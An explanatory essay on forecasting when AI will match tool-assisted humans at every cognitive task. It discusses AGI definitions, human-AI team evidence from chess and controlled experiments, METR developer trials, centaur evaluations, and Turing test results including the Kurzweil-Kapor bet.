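# Forecasting when AI will match tool-assisted humans at every cognitive task

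## The question and why it is hard to date

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved for decades, mostly in small steps, and many researchers expect it to match people at every kind of mental work one day. A stricter standard compares AI with a person who has tools, including a calculator, a search engine, specialist software and AI itself. The question is when AI working alone will do any cognitive task so well that nobody could tell its work from such a person's. *Arrival* is the point or period when this happens.

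Hardly anyone has published a forecast for this exact question, so the evidence comes mostly from related subjects. Forecasters have given many dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Experimenters have measured how people and AI systems perform as teams. Philosophers have long studied words such as "heap" and "bald", which clearly apply in some cases and clearly don't in others, with no evident boundary between them.

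### Four parts of the question

The standard of comparison is an *augmented human*, a person working with any tools available at the time, including AI. (Some writers use the term only for people with implants or brain interfaces, a much narrower group.) This standard rises as tools improve. A translator with the software of 2026 is a stronger competitor than the same translator was in 2016, and when a new AI model improves the machine's score, the translator can use that model too.

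A definition that uses "indistinguishable" must specify who examines the machine, for how long, and how to treat a machine that does better than humans. A machine that solves in a second what takes an engineer a week is easy to tell apart from the engineer, but it would be perverse to count that against the machine, so "indistinguishable" is best read as "no worse than".

"Any cognitive task" covers mental work such as drafting a contract, diagnosing an illness from a patient's records or proving a theorem. Nobody has a complete list of such tasks. If "any" is taken literally, a single task on which AI still falls short is enough to delay the date. Forecasters who take it to mean "nearly any" have to decide how many exceptions to allow.

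The remaining difficulty is gradual improvement. If ability rises in small steps, and at different speeds in different tasks, there may be no step that stands out as the one that mattered.

### What a forecast of a date contains

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years instead of naming one. She might give an event a 10% chance of happening by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2070, leaving 20% for later dates and for never. If T is the year of the event, her forecast is the function F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that the event has happened by year t. Her *median forecast* is the year in which F reaches one half, here 2040.

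A forecaster's median year may not be the year she thinks most likely. Two forecasters with the same median can also disagree widely, if one puts nearly all of the probability within five years of 2040 and the other puts a quarter of it after 2100. Someone who thinks the event will probably never happen has no median year.

This arithmetic requires T to be a definite quantity. Forecasters try to make it one by writing a *resolution criterion*, a rule for judging later whether the event has happened. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect the machines of 2035 to match augmented humans at 95% of office tasks and fail at the rest, and they agree on every other detail about those machines. Because Ana counts that as arrival and Ben does not, she gives a probability of 90% for 2035 and he gives 10%.

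Real forecasts show the same effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the RAND Corporation that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median dates for two similar-sounding targets were 69 years apart. Changes in how the surveyors framed a question moved the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stayed the same. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different dates, which suggests that they disagree about more than wording.

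### Events with a moment and events without one

Some events are easy to recognise when they happen, whether or not they were easy to predict. Astronomers can time a solar eclipse to the second years ahead, and everyone along its track sees the Moon cover the Sun. The first crewed Moon landing was far harder to predict. In 1960, well-informed people could reasonably have given very different years for it, or doubted that it would happen at all. But when the lander touched down on 20 July 1969, nobody had to consult a definition to know that people had landed on the Moon.

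By contrast, we can predict that a healthy child of five will be an adult at thirty, but no one can name the day on which adulthood starts. Legislators name one anyway, the eighteenth birthday in many countries, because courts and polling stations need a rule, and they often choose a different birthday for other purposes. The date is exact because legislators chose it, not because anything in particular happens to the person that day.

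A definition of AGI can give a precise date without telling people what they wanted to know. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions, cites press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a financial one, $100 billion in profits. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.) Accountants could date that event to the quarter. But few people would believe that the machines had become generally intelligent in that quarter, and a company could conceivably earn the money with systems that still failed at a great many tasks.

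### How the target changed

The difficulty is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question of whether machines can think. He argued that defining the terms by ordinary usage would mean settling the question with something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

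Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This is close to a modern resolution criterion, with an examiner, a time limit and a pass mark, and language models have since passed versions of the game. He then forecast that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction. An experimenter can settle the first forecast in an afternoon. Settling the second would take an opinion poll, and because usage changes gradually, there is no single day on which it comes true. Either forecast could come true without the other, and much of the later argument about AGI concerns the difference between passing a test and being widely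 accepted as thinking.

The term "artificial general intelligence" came much later. Its earliest reported use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper on arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud (1997) used it to mean AI that equals or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can take over in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The AI did not have to be conscious. His examples were running a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle.

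Gubrud doubted that machines would pause at the human level. A machine that merely reproduced human reasoning would probably surpass people at once, because it would never tire, would have direct access to fast processors and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling for each copy. He expected AI to develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". On that view, there is no year in which machines and people are level, because machines go from being ahead at some things and behind at others to being ahead overall. But he was comparing machines with people who lack the processors and databases. Augmented humans have them too, which removes part of the machine's advantage.

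Few people noticed Gubrud's phrase, and a group of AI researchers later came up with it again. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The working title had been "Real AI", which Goertzel dropped as too provocative because narrow AI is real too, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said the new name appealed to researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of broad, humanlike ability while building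 systems for single tasks such as chess.

Goertzel himself writes that no real intelligence is totally general, and that every system has limits and handles some kinds of problem better than others. The same caution applies to "any cognitive task". No individual person could pass a test covering every such task, so AI has to be compared with a different expert for each task, or with a whole profession.

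The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" excludes tools that need a person to steer them. "Outperform" sets a higher bar than matching humans, but "most" sets a much lower one than "any", and "economically valuable" excludes work that nobody pays for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores several families of AGI definitions, gives the charter only partial marks, on the grounds that OpenAI never specified the boundaries of occupation, quality, supervision, cost and time.

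Those omissions matter because OpenAI attached a promise to the definition. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the terms above, the project's median date must be less than two years away. Two parties who mean different things by "success" can disagree about whether that condition holds, however well they understand the project. OpenAI has also changed its own description of AGI. A later page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes it as AI systems "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work or its value.

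Meanwhile, the range of tasks used to define AGI shrank. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. A later test, often credited to Steve Wozniak of Apple, requires a machine to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and, as Mitchell told Scientific American, the common definitions lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of anything a person could do at a computer with an Internet connection. The Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing, to most of the economically valuable tasks a person could do at a computer.

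The definitions have not narrowed steadily, however. METR limits its own target to non-physical work but sets the bar at expert level and includes projects that last for months. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) collects differing definitions from the companies. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has described AGI as the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes a hiring test in which an agent does a job without revealing that it is a machine and passes if the employer hires it. Mann would call AI transformative once machines pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Some people have also raised the bar. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people who now say AGI mean something superhuman. He himself thinks AGI came with the first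 large language models, whereas others Musser interviewed think today's systems still lack something essential.

### What the existing forecasts are forecasts of

Most published dates are for AGI in one of these senses or for *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the target in surveys of AI researchers run by the research group AI Impacts. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Both targets differ from the augmented-human standard but are logically related to it.

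On any fixed list of tasks, people who may use tools do at least as well as people who may not, provided that they know when not to use them. A machine that matches tool-assisted humans on the list therefore also matches unaided ones, so arrival cannot come before parity with unaided people, and it can come much later. A forecast that defines AGI by comparison with unaided humans thus gives, at best, an earliest date for arrival, and only if its definition covers no tasks that arrival leaves out.

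A median forecast for HLMI is evidence about the general pace of progress, but it sets neither an earliest nor a latest date for arrival. Arrival could come before HLMI, because HLMI also includes physical tasks and a condition on cost. Machines might equal augmented humans at all mental work while no robot could yet replumb a bathroom. HLMI could instead come first if "human workers" means workers without AI, which the wording leaves open. Machines might then beat every such worker at every task, while a person using those machines still did better than the machines alone.

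Some people in the field have given up on a date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived. By September 2026, OpenAI was suggesting that AGI might have arrived with its newest model. The essay *agi (disambiguation)*, on jasmi.news, goes further and predicts that "we won't know AGI when we see it" because some company will announce it, people will argue about whether it counts, and the world outside will look much as it did the day before.

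Remarks of this kind combine the claim that people may recognise the arrival only in hindsight with the claim that they would still disagree about its date. Both can be true if hindsight shows that machines have caught up with tool-assisted humans but not when they did, much as a parent can be sure that a daughter has grown up without knowing which year it happened.

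## The augmented human as the standard of comparison

When AI will match humans at every cognitive task depends heavily on which tools the humans can use. A lawyer with an afternoon to find the risky clauses in a long contract could work from the contract and her memory alone. She could add ordinary office tools, such as a legal database and a program that compares drafts. Or she could also use the best AI on the market and check its list of clauses against her own.

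A lawyer working without tools is a nearly fixed standard, because human memory and attention change little from one decade to the next. With ordinary tools, she improves slowly, as the tools do. With AI, she improves with every new model, so the standard that AI has to match rises as AI improves.

An AI working alone can catch up with a lawyer who uses it, because a better model doesn't always help her as much as it helps the AI alone. Suppose she always catches clauses that conflict with local law, and the AI always misses them. If the next model catches them too, the AI's own score rises and the team's score stays the same. If the next model instead spots a kind of risk that both of them used to miss, the two scores rise equally and the gap remains. So the AI catches up only by learning to do what the lawyer had been doing for the team, and fast progress on everything else doesn't narrow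 the gap.

### The human contribution

The *human contribution* is the size of this gap, meaning the team's score minus the machine's score alone. AI has arrived at a task only if the human contribution is zero or less. The following invented example uses a test marked out of 100 and a new model each year.

| Year | Human alone | Machine alone | Team | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
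| 2 | 60 | 65 | 80 | 15 |
| 3 | 60 | 85 | 88 | 3 |
| 4 | 60 | 92 | 92 | 0 |

The machine passes the unaided human in year two. AI then beats people at the test, but an employer who dismissed the people that year would lose 15 points. The machine does not match the team until year four. By then the team's score has risen from 70 to 92, although the human has not improved.

A human-AI team sometimes scores lower than its AI would alone, because people overrule correct answers and waste time. A person could avoid this by accepting every answer the AI gave, which would make the team's score equal to the AI's. The definition of an augmented human therefore needs to specify how well she uses the AI. If she is a typical user, the AI may match her partly because she uses it badly. If she is a skilled user who knows when to defer, her contribution never falls below zero, and the AI matches her when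 that contribution reaches zero. The skilled user is the better standard for a forecast about AI, because better training could delay a date that depends on people's mistakes.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, applies a similar test to whole sectors of the economy. She defines three milestones on the blog Planned Obsolescence by asking what would happen to a sector's output if its humans, or its AIs, suddenly stopped work. *Adequacy* is the first time that removing the humans would reduce output by less than 100%, so the AIs could just about keep going by themselves. *Parity* is the first time that removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the humans would. *Supremacy* is the first time that output would rise if the humans left.

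Farming has not reached even adequacy. If everyone stopped farm work tomorrow, the tractors and harvesters would sit idle and people would starve. Yet removing the machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines each make the other more productive. So one cannot work out how much a sector needs its people from how much it needs its machines.

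In symbols, let *Y*(H, A) be output with both humans and AIs, *Y*(0, A) output without the humans and *Y*(H, 0) output without the AIs. Then:

- adequacy means *Y*(0, A) > 0;
- parity means *Y*(0, A) > *Y*(H, 0);
- supremacy means *Y*(0, A) > *Y*(H, A).

On the same scale, arrival means *Y*(0, A) ≥ *Y*(H, A), so the human contribution is zero or less. If the AIs are at all useful, *Y*(H, A) is greater than *Y*(H, 0), so a sector at arrival has already passed parity. Supremacy implies arrival, because under supremacy output rises when the humans leave. Arrival therefore lies between parity and supremacy, and much nearer to supremacy, which requires only that the humans reduce output rather than add nothing to it.

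If we read the scores in the invented example as output, parity comes in year two, when removing the humans would reduce output by 19% and removing the AIs would reduce it by 25%. Arrival comes in year four, and supremacy hasn't happened by the last year in the table.

Cotra's own definition of "full automation of AI R&D" falls between these points. It is met if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the figure arbitrary and describes the result as somewhat better than parity. That description holds only if AIs are contributing a great deal by then. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 units with both humans and AIs, 90 without AIs and 80 without humans. Firing the staff would reduce output by 20%, which meets her threshold, but the laboratory is short of parity because removing the AIs would reduce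 output by only 10%. In the invented example, the 25% threshold is met in year two, two years before arrival. Cotra warns that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast.

Her milestones differ from arrival in what they cover and in counting cost. A sector includes physical work, and a total can hide a few tasks at which people are still better. Supremacy also counts the cost of employing people, including their food. A firm measuring output per dollar would therefore reach supremacy while people still improved the work slightly, if that improvement was worth less than their wages. The ordering above holds when both are measured in the same way and human time is treated as free.

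### Chess

Cotra's example of supremacy is chess, the one demanding mental task at which unaided people, machines and teams have all competed for decades. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 but lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. The rematch was a single short match against a specialised machine, and some people disputed the conditions. Little doubt remained that computers could beat the best unaided players after a program on an ordinary desktop computer defeated a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006.

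Kasparov proposed that people and computers play on the same side, in a form of the game he called Advanced Chess. In June 1998, he and Veselin Topalov played a six-game match in León, Spain, each with an hour per game and the help of a chess engine (a program that searches for the best move). They drew 3–3. Because both men had an engine, the match could not show whether a player with an engine was better than an engine alone.

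Larger "freestyle" tournaments, which allowed nearly any combination of people and programs, began online in 2005. Grandmasters took part, but two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first one, apparently because they were so good at using the software. Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, later compared such teams with engines in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves in 850 team performances from the eight main tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and in almost as many performances by engines playing alone. If teams and engines had been equally good, teams would have filled about half of the top places. Teams filled 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly less than half when ranked by the average size of their errors.

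So even the best data on that period are mixed. The comparison was also slightly unfair, because the engines that did best on errors had more time than the teams. And a team that consults several engines and plays the move they agree on may often match Stockfish's moves without playing better chess.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who had discussed freestyle chess in *Average Is Over*, suggested in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) that human help was ceasing to matter in the game. He listed four things a person could still do for an engine: steer its search towards promising lines, notice where different programs disagreed and make them look deeper, manage the clock, and set a trap in an opening that the opposing program was known to play. He expected most of these to become harder as engines improved. He thought noticing disagreements would remain useful longest,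 although the person would have to look deeper and deeper to find one that mattered.

Cowen's answer depended on how much time the players had. In games of a minute or less, people had added nothing to the engine's play for years. In games of ninety minutes, the best teams had been stronger than engines in about 2008, but "2013 or 2014 may be another story". At a day per move, people still helped. His evidence for the ninety-minute date was a discussion on a forum for users of the engine Rybka, and he said all of this needed more systematic testing. Some better evidence came in 2017, when an engine won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes and the best human-computer team came third. One tournament isn't enough to show that engines had overtaken teams, and Kasparov was still confident that year that a team with the right operator would beat the strongest computer.

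In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, human help stayed useful for longer. In 2005 the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer, in a match that took months. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players consult engines but requires them to decide their own moves. Jon Edwards wrote *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) just after winning the federation's 32nd world championship. In 2017 he had beaten the reigning Russian champion with a new opening move that he thought of himself and then confirmed by computer. The move appears to lose a piece, and neither people nor engines had identified its strength.

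Edwards thinks that this kind of chess ended when engines based on neural networks came into use, about two years before he wrote. Strong correspondence tournaments now regularly finish without a single win. Edwards took the world title with only two wins, one of them because his opponent made a clerical error. According to a commenter in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a LessWrong discussion, the other opponent had withdrawn from the tournament. If so, Edwards won neither game by playing better moves.

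Edwards still believes that he had something to contribute. In his game against Sergey Osipov in the same final, he spent nearly forty moves manoeuvring to make Osipov advance one pawn, a plan that he says no computer would have found. A sceptic on LessWrong replied that a sequence must be inferior if a superhuman engine would not consider it. Another commenter, Yair Halberstadt, answered that Stockfish cannot search thirty moves ahead, although a person without Stockfish would lose to some tactical error along the way. Halberstadt is right that a machine can be far stronger overall and still have a weakness that a person can make up for. But Edwards drew the game, so his plan did not improve his score.

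The many draws make the remaining question hard to settle. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, and two nearly perfect sides will draw almost every game even if one understands the position better. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion proposed a direct test, in which 100 people would each play correspondence games against the three best engines, limited to perhaps two hours of computing per move. The contributor guessed that the people would come out slightly ahead, if only by exploiting known bugs. Nobody in the discussion reported having tried the test.

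Cowen returned to the subject in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). In a "centaur", a team of human and machine, he wrote that the human's main job had usually been to decide which program to trust when programs disagreed, and that a program could now do this too. His example was a system that combined up to ten versions of DeepMind's AlphaZero, each trained to play in a different style. It was stronger than AlphaZero alone, and better at a kind of puzzle that ordinary engines get wrong. This shows that choosing between engines is a cognitive task that a machine can take over. It doesn't show that the machine chooses better than a person would, because no human team took part in the comparison.

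Depending on the pace of play and whose account one accepts, human help stopped mattering before 2013, in about 2013 or 2014, by 2017, or in about 2021, or has not quite stopped yet. Unaided players had lost their lead by 2006 at the latest. At the slowest pace of play, there were therefore at least eleven years when machines were better than any unaided person but a person with a machine could still be better than the machine alone.

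Other kinds of work may not follow the pattern of chess. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in a comment preserved in *Gwern about centaurs*, claimed that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years before the human became a liability. A reader objected that games with fixed rules and nothing hidden are a poor guide to human work in general. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise from chess while it favoured humans. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't make generalising from chess any safer, and by Edwards's account human-machine teams stayed useful in correspondence chess for more than ten years. Chess engines don't develop their successors, but AIs that do research would speed up their own improvement, and for this reason Cotra guesses that AI research could go from parity to supremacy within about a year.

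### Experiments with human-AI teams

Outside chess, the most systematic evidence comes from experiments that tested people, AI and human-AI teams on the same task. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers and found 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported all three scores. These papers described 106 experiments, from which the researchers calculated 370 effect sizes. To pool results from very different tests, they expressed each effect size as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

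On average, teams of a person and an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

This average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both, scoring 0.46 standard deviations above people alone. When the AI was better, the team scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone, so the human contribution was negative 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%, a human contribution of 17 percentage points. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team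 69%, a contribution of minus 4 points.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did best, and these were too few to show a reliable benefit. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

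The hotel reviews also show that it may mean little for an AI to match tool-assisted humans at one task. The AI was right about only 73% of the reviews, yet it did better than the people who had its help. Those people would have matched its score if they had deferred to it every time.

Nearly all of these experiments used systems much weaker than today's, and about 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In the smaller group of tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, teams outperformed the better partner by an effect size of 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably is not. Much of the work that people now give to language models involves creating something.

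Later studies of language models suggest that results depend on how people use them. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Chen and Chan on creative work. Non-experts who wrote their own text and asked the model for comments came closer to expert quality. Experts who let the model write the first version did worse, because its draft anchored their thinking. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Woelfle and colleagues on appraising published medical evidence, in which people and AI together assessed systematic reviews with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. On that kind of task, the AI of 2024 had not overtaken the augmented human, and human help still improved its results.

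### Developers who won't work without AI

The most informative recent trials are in software, where METR has run two. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to make them faster. For this group at that time, a person with AI was a lower standard of comparison than the same person with ordinary tools.

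In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer AI tools. Its 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that with AI the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how large.

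METR had trouble forming a control group that worked without AI. More of the developers it approached now said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even when paid to do tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most, so the results understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it difficult to say how long any one task had taken.

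METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but this would put off even more of the people who rely on it. The same problem is likely to spread to other professions as AI becomes an ordinary tool, and "a person with ordinary tools" and "a person with AI" will then describe the same standard.

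However, this problem matters less than it seems for forecasting when AI will match tool-assisted humans. METR's trials measured how much AI adds to a developer's work, which requires someone to work without AI. The forecast depends instead on how much the developer adds to the AI's work. Measuring that requires a control group of AI working alone, which needs no volunteers, but neither trial included one.

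In a machine-only control, it is hard to define "alone". In everyday use, people choose tasks that suit the AI, correct its first attempts and do the awkward parts themselves. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, figures on the tasks that users complete with an AI system therefore reflect the user's contribution as well as the system's. A fair control would have to give the machine the client's original, unedited description of the task.

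### The case for testing teams

Hardly anyone tests AI in this way. Benchmarks usually score a model's answers to a set of questions and compare the result with a human score. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that researchers should make much more use of *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. Their main reason is that developers improve whatever the tests measure, so testing AI alone encourages them to build systems that replace people. Centaur evaluations would also show whether a system is helpful and whether users can understand it, and they could stay difficult after models have mastered standard benchmark questions.

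A centaur evaluation has to specify who the human is, what the human and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. *AI should not be an imitation game*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's description of the project, defines the score as a production function like those economists use for firms, *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is the computing budget and *L* is minutes of human time. The human-only score is *f*(0, *L*), the AI-only score is *f*(*K*, 0) and the team's score is *f*(*K*, *L*). The human contribution is *f*(*K*, *L*) − *f*(*K*, 0), and the derivative ∂*f*/∂*L* gives the value of one more minute of the person's time.

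This notation makes the test for arrival more exact. The person's contribution has to be zero or less for every amount of human time that the task allows. Showing that a person adds nothing in five minutes isn't enough, because in chess people added nothing at a minute per game while they were still useful at a day per move. The result also depends on the computing budget. If both sides have the same *K*, the comparison tests whether the person adds anything. If the machine working alone also gets extra computing worth the person's wages, the comparison tests whether she adds more than that money would, and a machine could pass that test years earlier.

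Such tests are rare partly because they are slow and expensive, their results are harder to reproduce, and many machine-learning teams have little experience running experiments on people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds a cultural reason. Since Turing's imitation game, it says, researchers have thought of intelligence as the ability to pass for human, so using a human helper looks like cheating. The project's own evaluations were still in preparation when the lab described them.

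Kulveit and colleagues make the same case with more emphasis on AI that cooperates well. They answer the objection about cost by proposing three levels of testing: cheap tests of the AI alone, then tests with AI models that imitate human users, and finally trials with real people for systems close to release. They concede that the imitations probably lack the fatigue, moods and biases of real users. This is a serious weakness for measuring the human contribution, which depends partly on those traits. They also cite a finding by Bansal and colleagues that making an AI more accurate on its own can make the team perform worse if people find the new system harder to predict.

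The date when AI matches tool-assisted humans depends partly on what developers choose to build, and this programme would influence that choice if it succeeded. Developers who trained their systems to work well in teams with people would raise the team's score, perhaps more than the machine's own, so the date would be later than under the present benchmarks.

### People who merge with machines

All of this assumes that one can tell the person from the tool. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that people will merge with their machines through brain implants that connect them to external computers. An early implant would only make the augmented human faster. If she could consult an engine as fast as she can remember a name, she might again be useful in some of the fast games where a human partner now only hinders the engine.

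A complete merger of human and machine would undermine the comparison. Suppose a device has stored some of a woman's memories and done some of her reasoning for twenty years. Switching it off would injure her, so testing her without it would not show how an unaided person performs. The device without her brain would also be a fragment of her rather than an independent machine. Researchers could still compare her with AI systems that had never been part of anyone, but they could no longer tell how much of her score came from the human.

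## What "indistinguishable at any cognitive task" would require

Even when everyone agrees on which work the machine did alone, judges still have to decide whether it is as good as a tool-assisted human's. Their verdict depends on how closely they examine the work and how many kinds of task they consider.

### How closely the judges look

Suppose a judge reads pairs of contracts, one drafted by a machine and the other by a lawyer with every available tool, and guesses which one the machine wrote. A judge who sees no difference will be right about half the time. Over a few dozen pairs, though, some judges who can't tell the difference will score well above half by luck, and some who can will be unlucky and score no better than half.

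Experimenters usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. By those standards, showing that a judge can tell a machine from a human takes about 200 judgments if the judge is right 60% of the time, and about 4,900 if the judge is right 52% of the time. The number needed is roughly 2/*d*², where *d* is the judge's accuracy minus one half, so halving the judge's advantage over guessing quadruples the number of judgments. With only 200 judgments, an experimenter would fail to detect the 52% judge's advantage about nine times in ten, and might report in good faith that nobody could tell the difference.

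An average score across judges can also hide one judge who can tell the difference. If 19 judges in 20 are guessing and the twentieth is right 90% of the time, the group is right 52% of the time, and the experimenter needs thousands of judgments to distinguish that from chance. Testing the twentieth judge alone would take about twelve judgments. "Indistinguishable" might mean that typical judges can't tell, or that no judge can, which is a much stronger claim.

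Testing for "no worse than" requires a different experiment, in which judges say which contract is better and the experimenter has to rule out that the machine's contracts are worse by more than a tolerable margin. If both sets of contracts are equally good, so that each wins half the comparisons, ruling out a shortfall of more than five percentage points takes about 785 comparisons, and ruling out more than two points takes about 4,900. Statistics can't determine the right margin, since a client might tolerate a five-point shortfall in a sales letter but none in a dosage calculation.

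### What a short Turing test measures

Results on the Turing test, the most famous test of indistinguishability, depend on the same choices. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) gave each judge a five-minute text conversation with either a person or a machine. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, which is close to chance and explains the title. But they took real people for human 67% of the time, 13 points more often than GPT-4.

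A year later, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the harder three-party version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. They tested 126 psychology students and then 158 paid online participants, for a total of 1,023 usable games. To check that judges were paying attention, some games used ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which judges chose only 23% of the time. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time (74 of 107 games with students and 111 of 147 online).

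Taken literally, this means GPT-4.5 was easy to distinguish from people. A judge who always picked the partner that seemed less human would have found the real person in 73% of games. The result counts as a pass only because a machine passes the test if it seems at least as human as the person.

Students chose the other strong model, Meta's Llama 3.1, as the human in 49 of 108 games, or 45%, which Jones and Bergen could not distinguish from guessing. But with 108 games, they had a good chance of detecting only judges who were right about 63% of the time or more, so the students may have been slightly better than chance without it being detected.

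The main objection to such tests is that a short chat measures imitation. The instructions for GPT-4.5 described a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who usually replies in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. Without this persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable reasons for judging a partner human.

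Jones and Bergen accept much of this and call the test a measure of humanlikeness. They add that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person who was also trying to seem human. This is a good defence of the result as evidence about imitation. But the result doesn't help forecast when AI will match tool-assisted humans, because a machine that passes by hiding its knowledge hasn't had to demonstrate its abilities. The experiment also lacked the longer conversations, expert judges and rewards for accuracy that Jones and Bergen suggest for future tests.

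### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass a stricter version of the Turing test by 2029. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules for a Turing test. Three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, by text for two hours per candidate, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Candidates don't have to tell the truth, so the computer can claim to have had a childhood.

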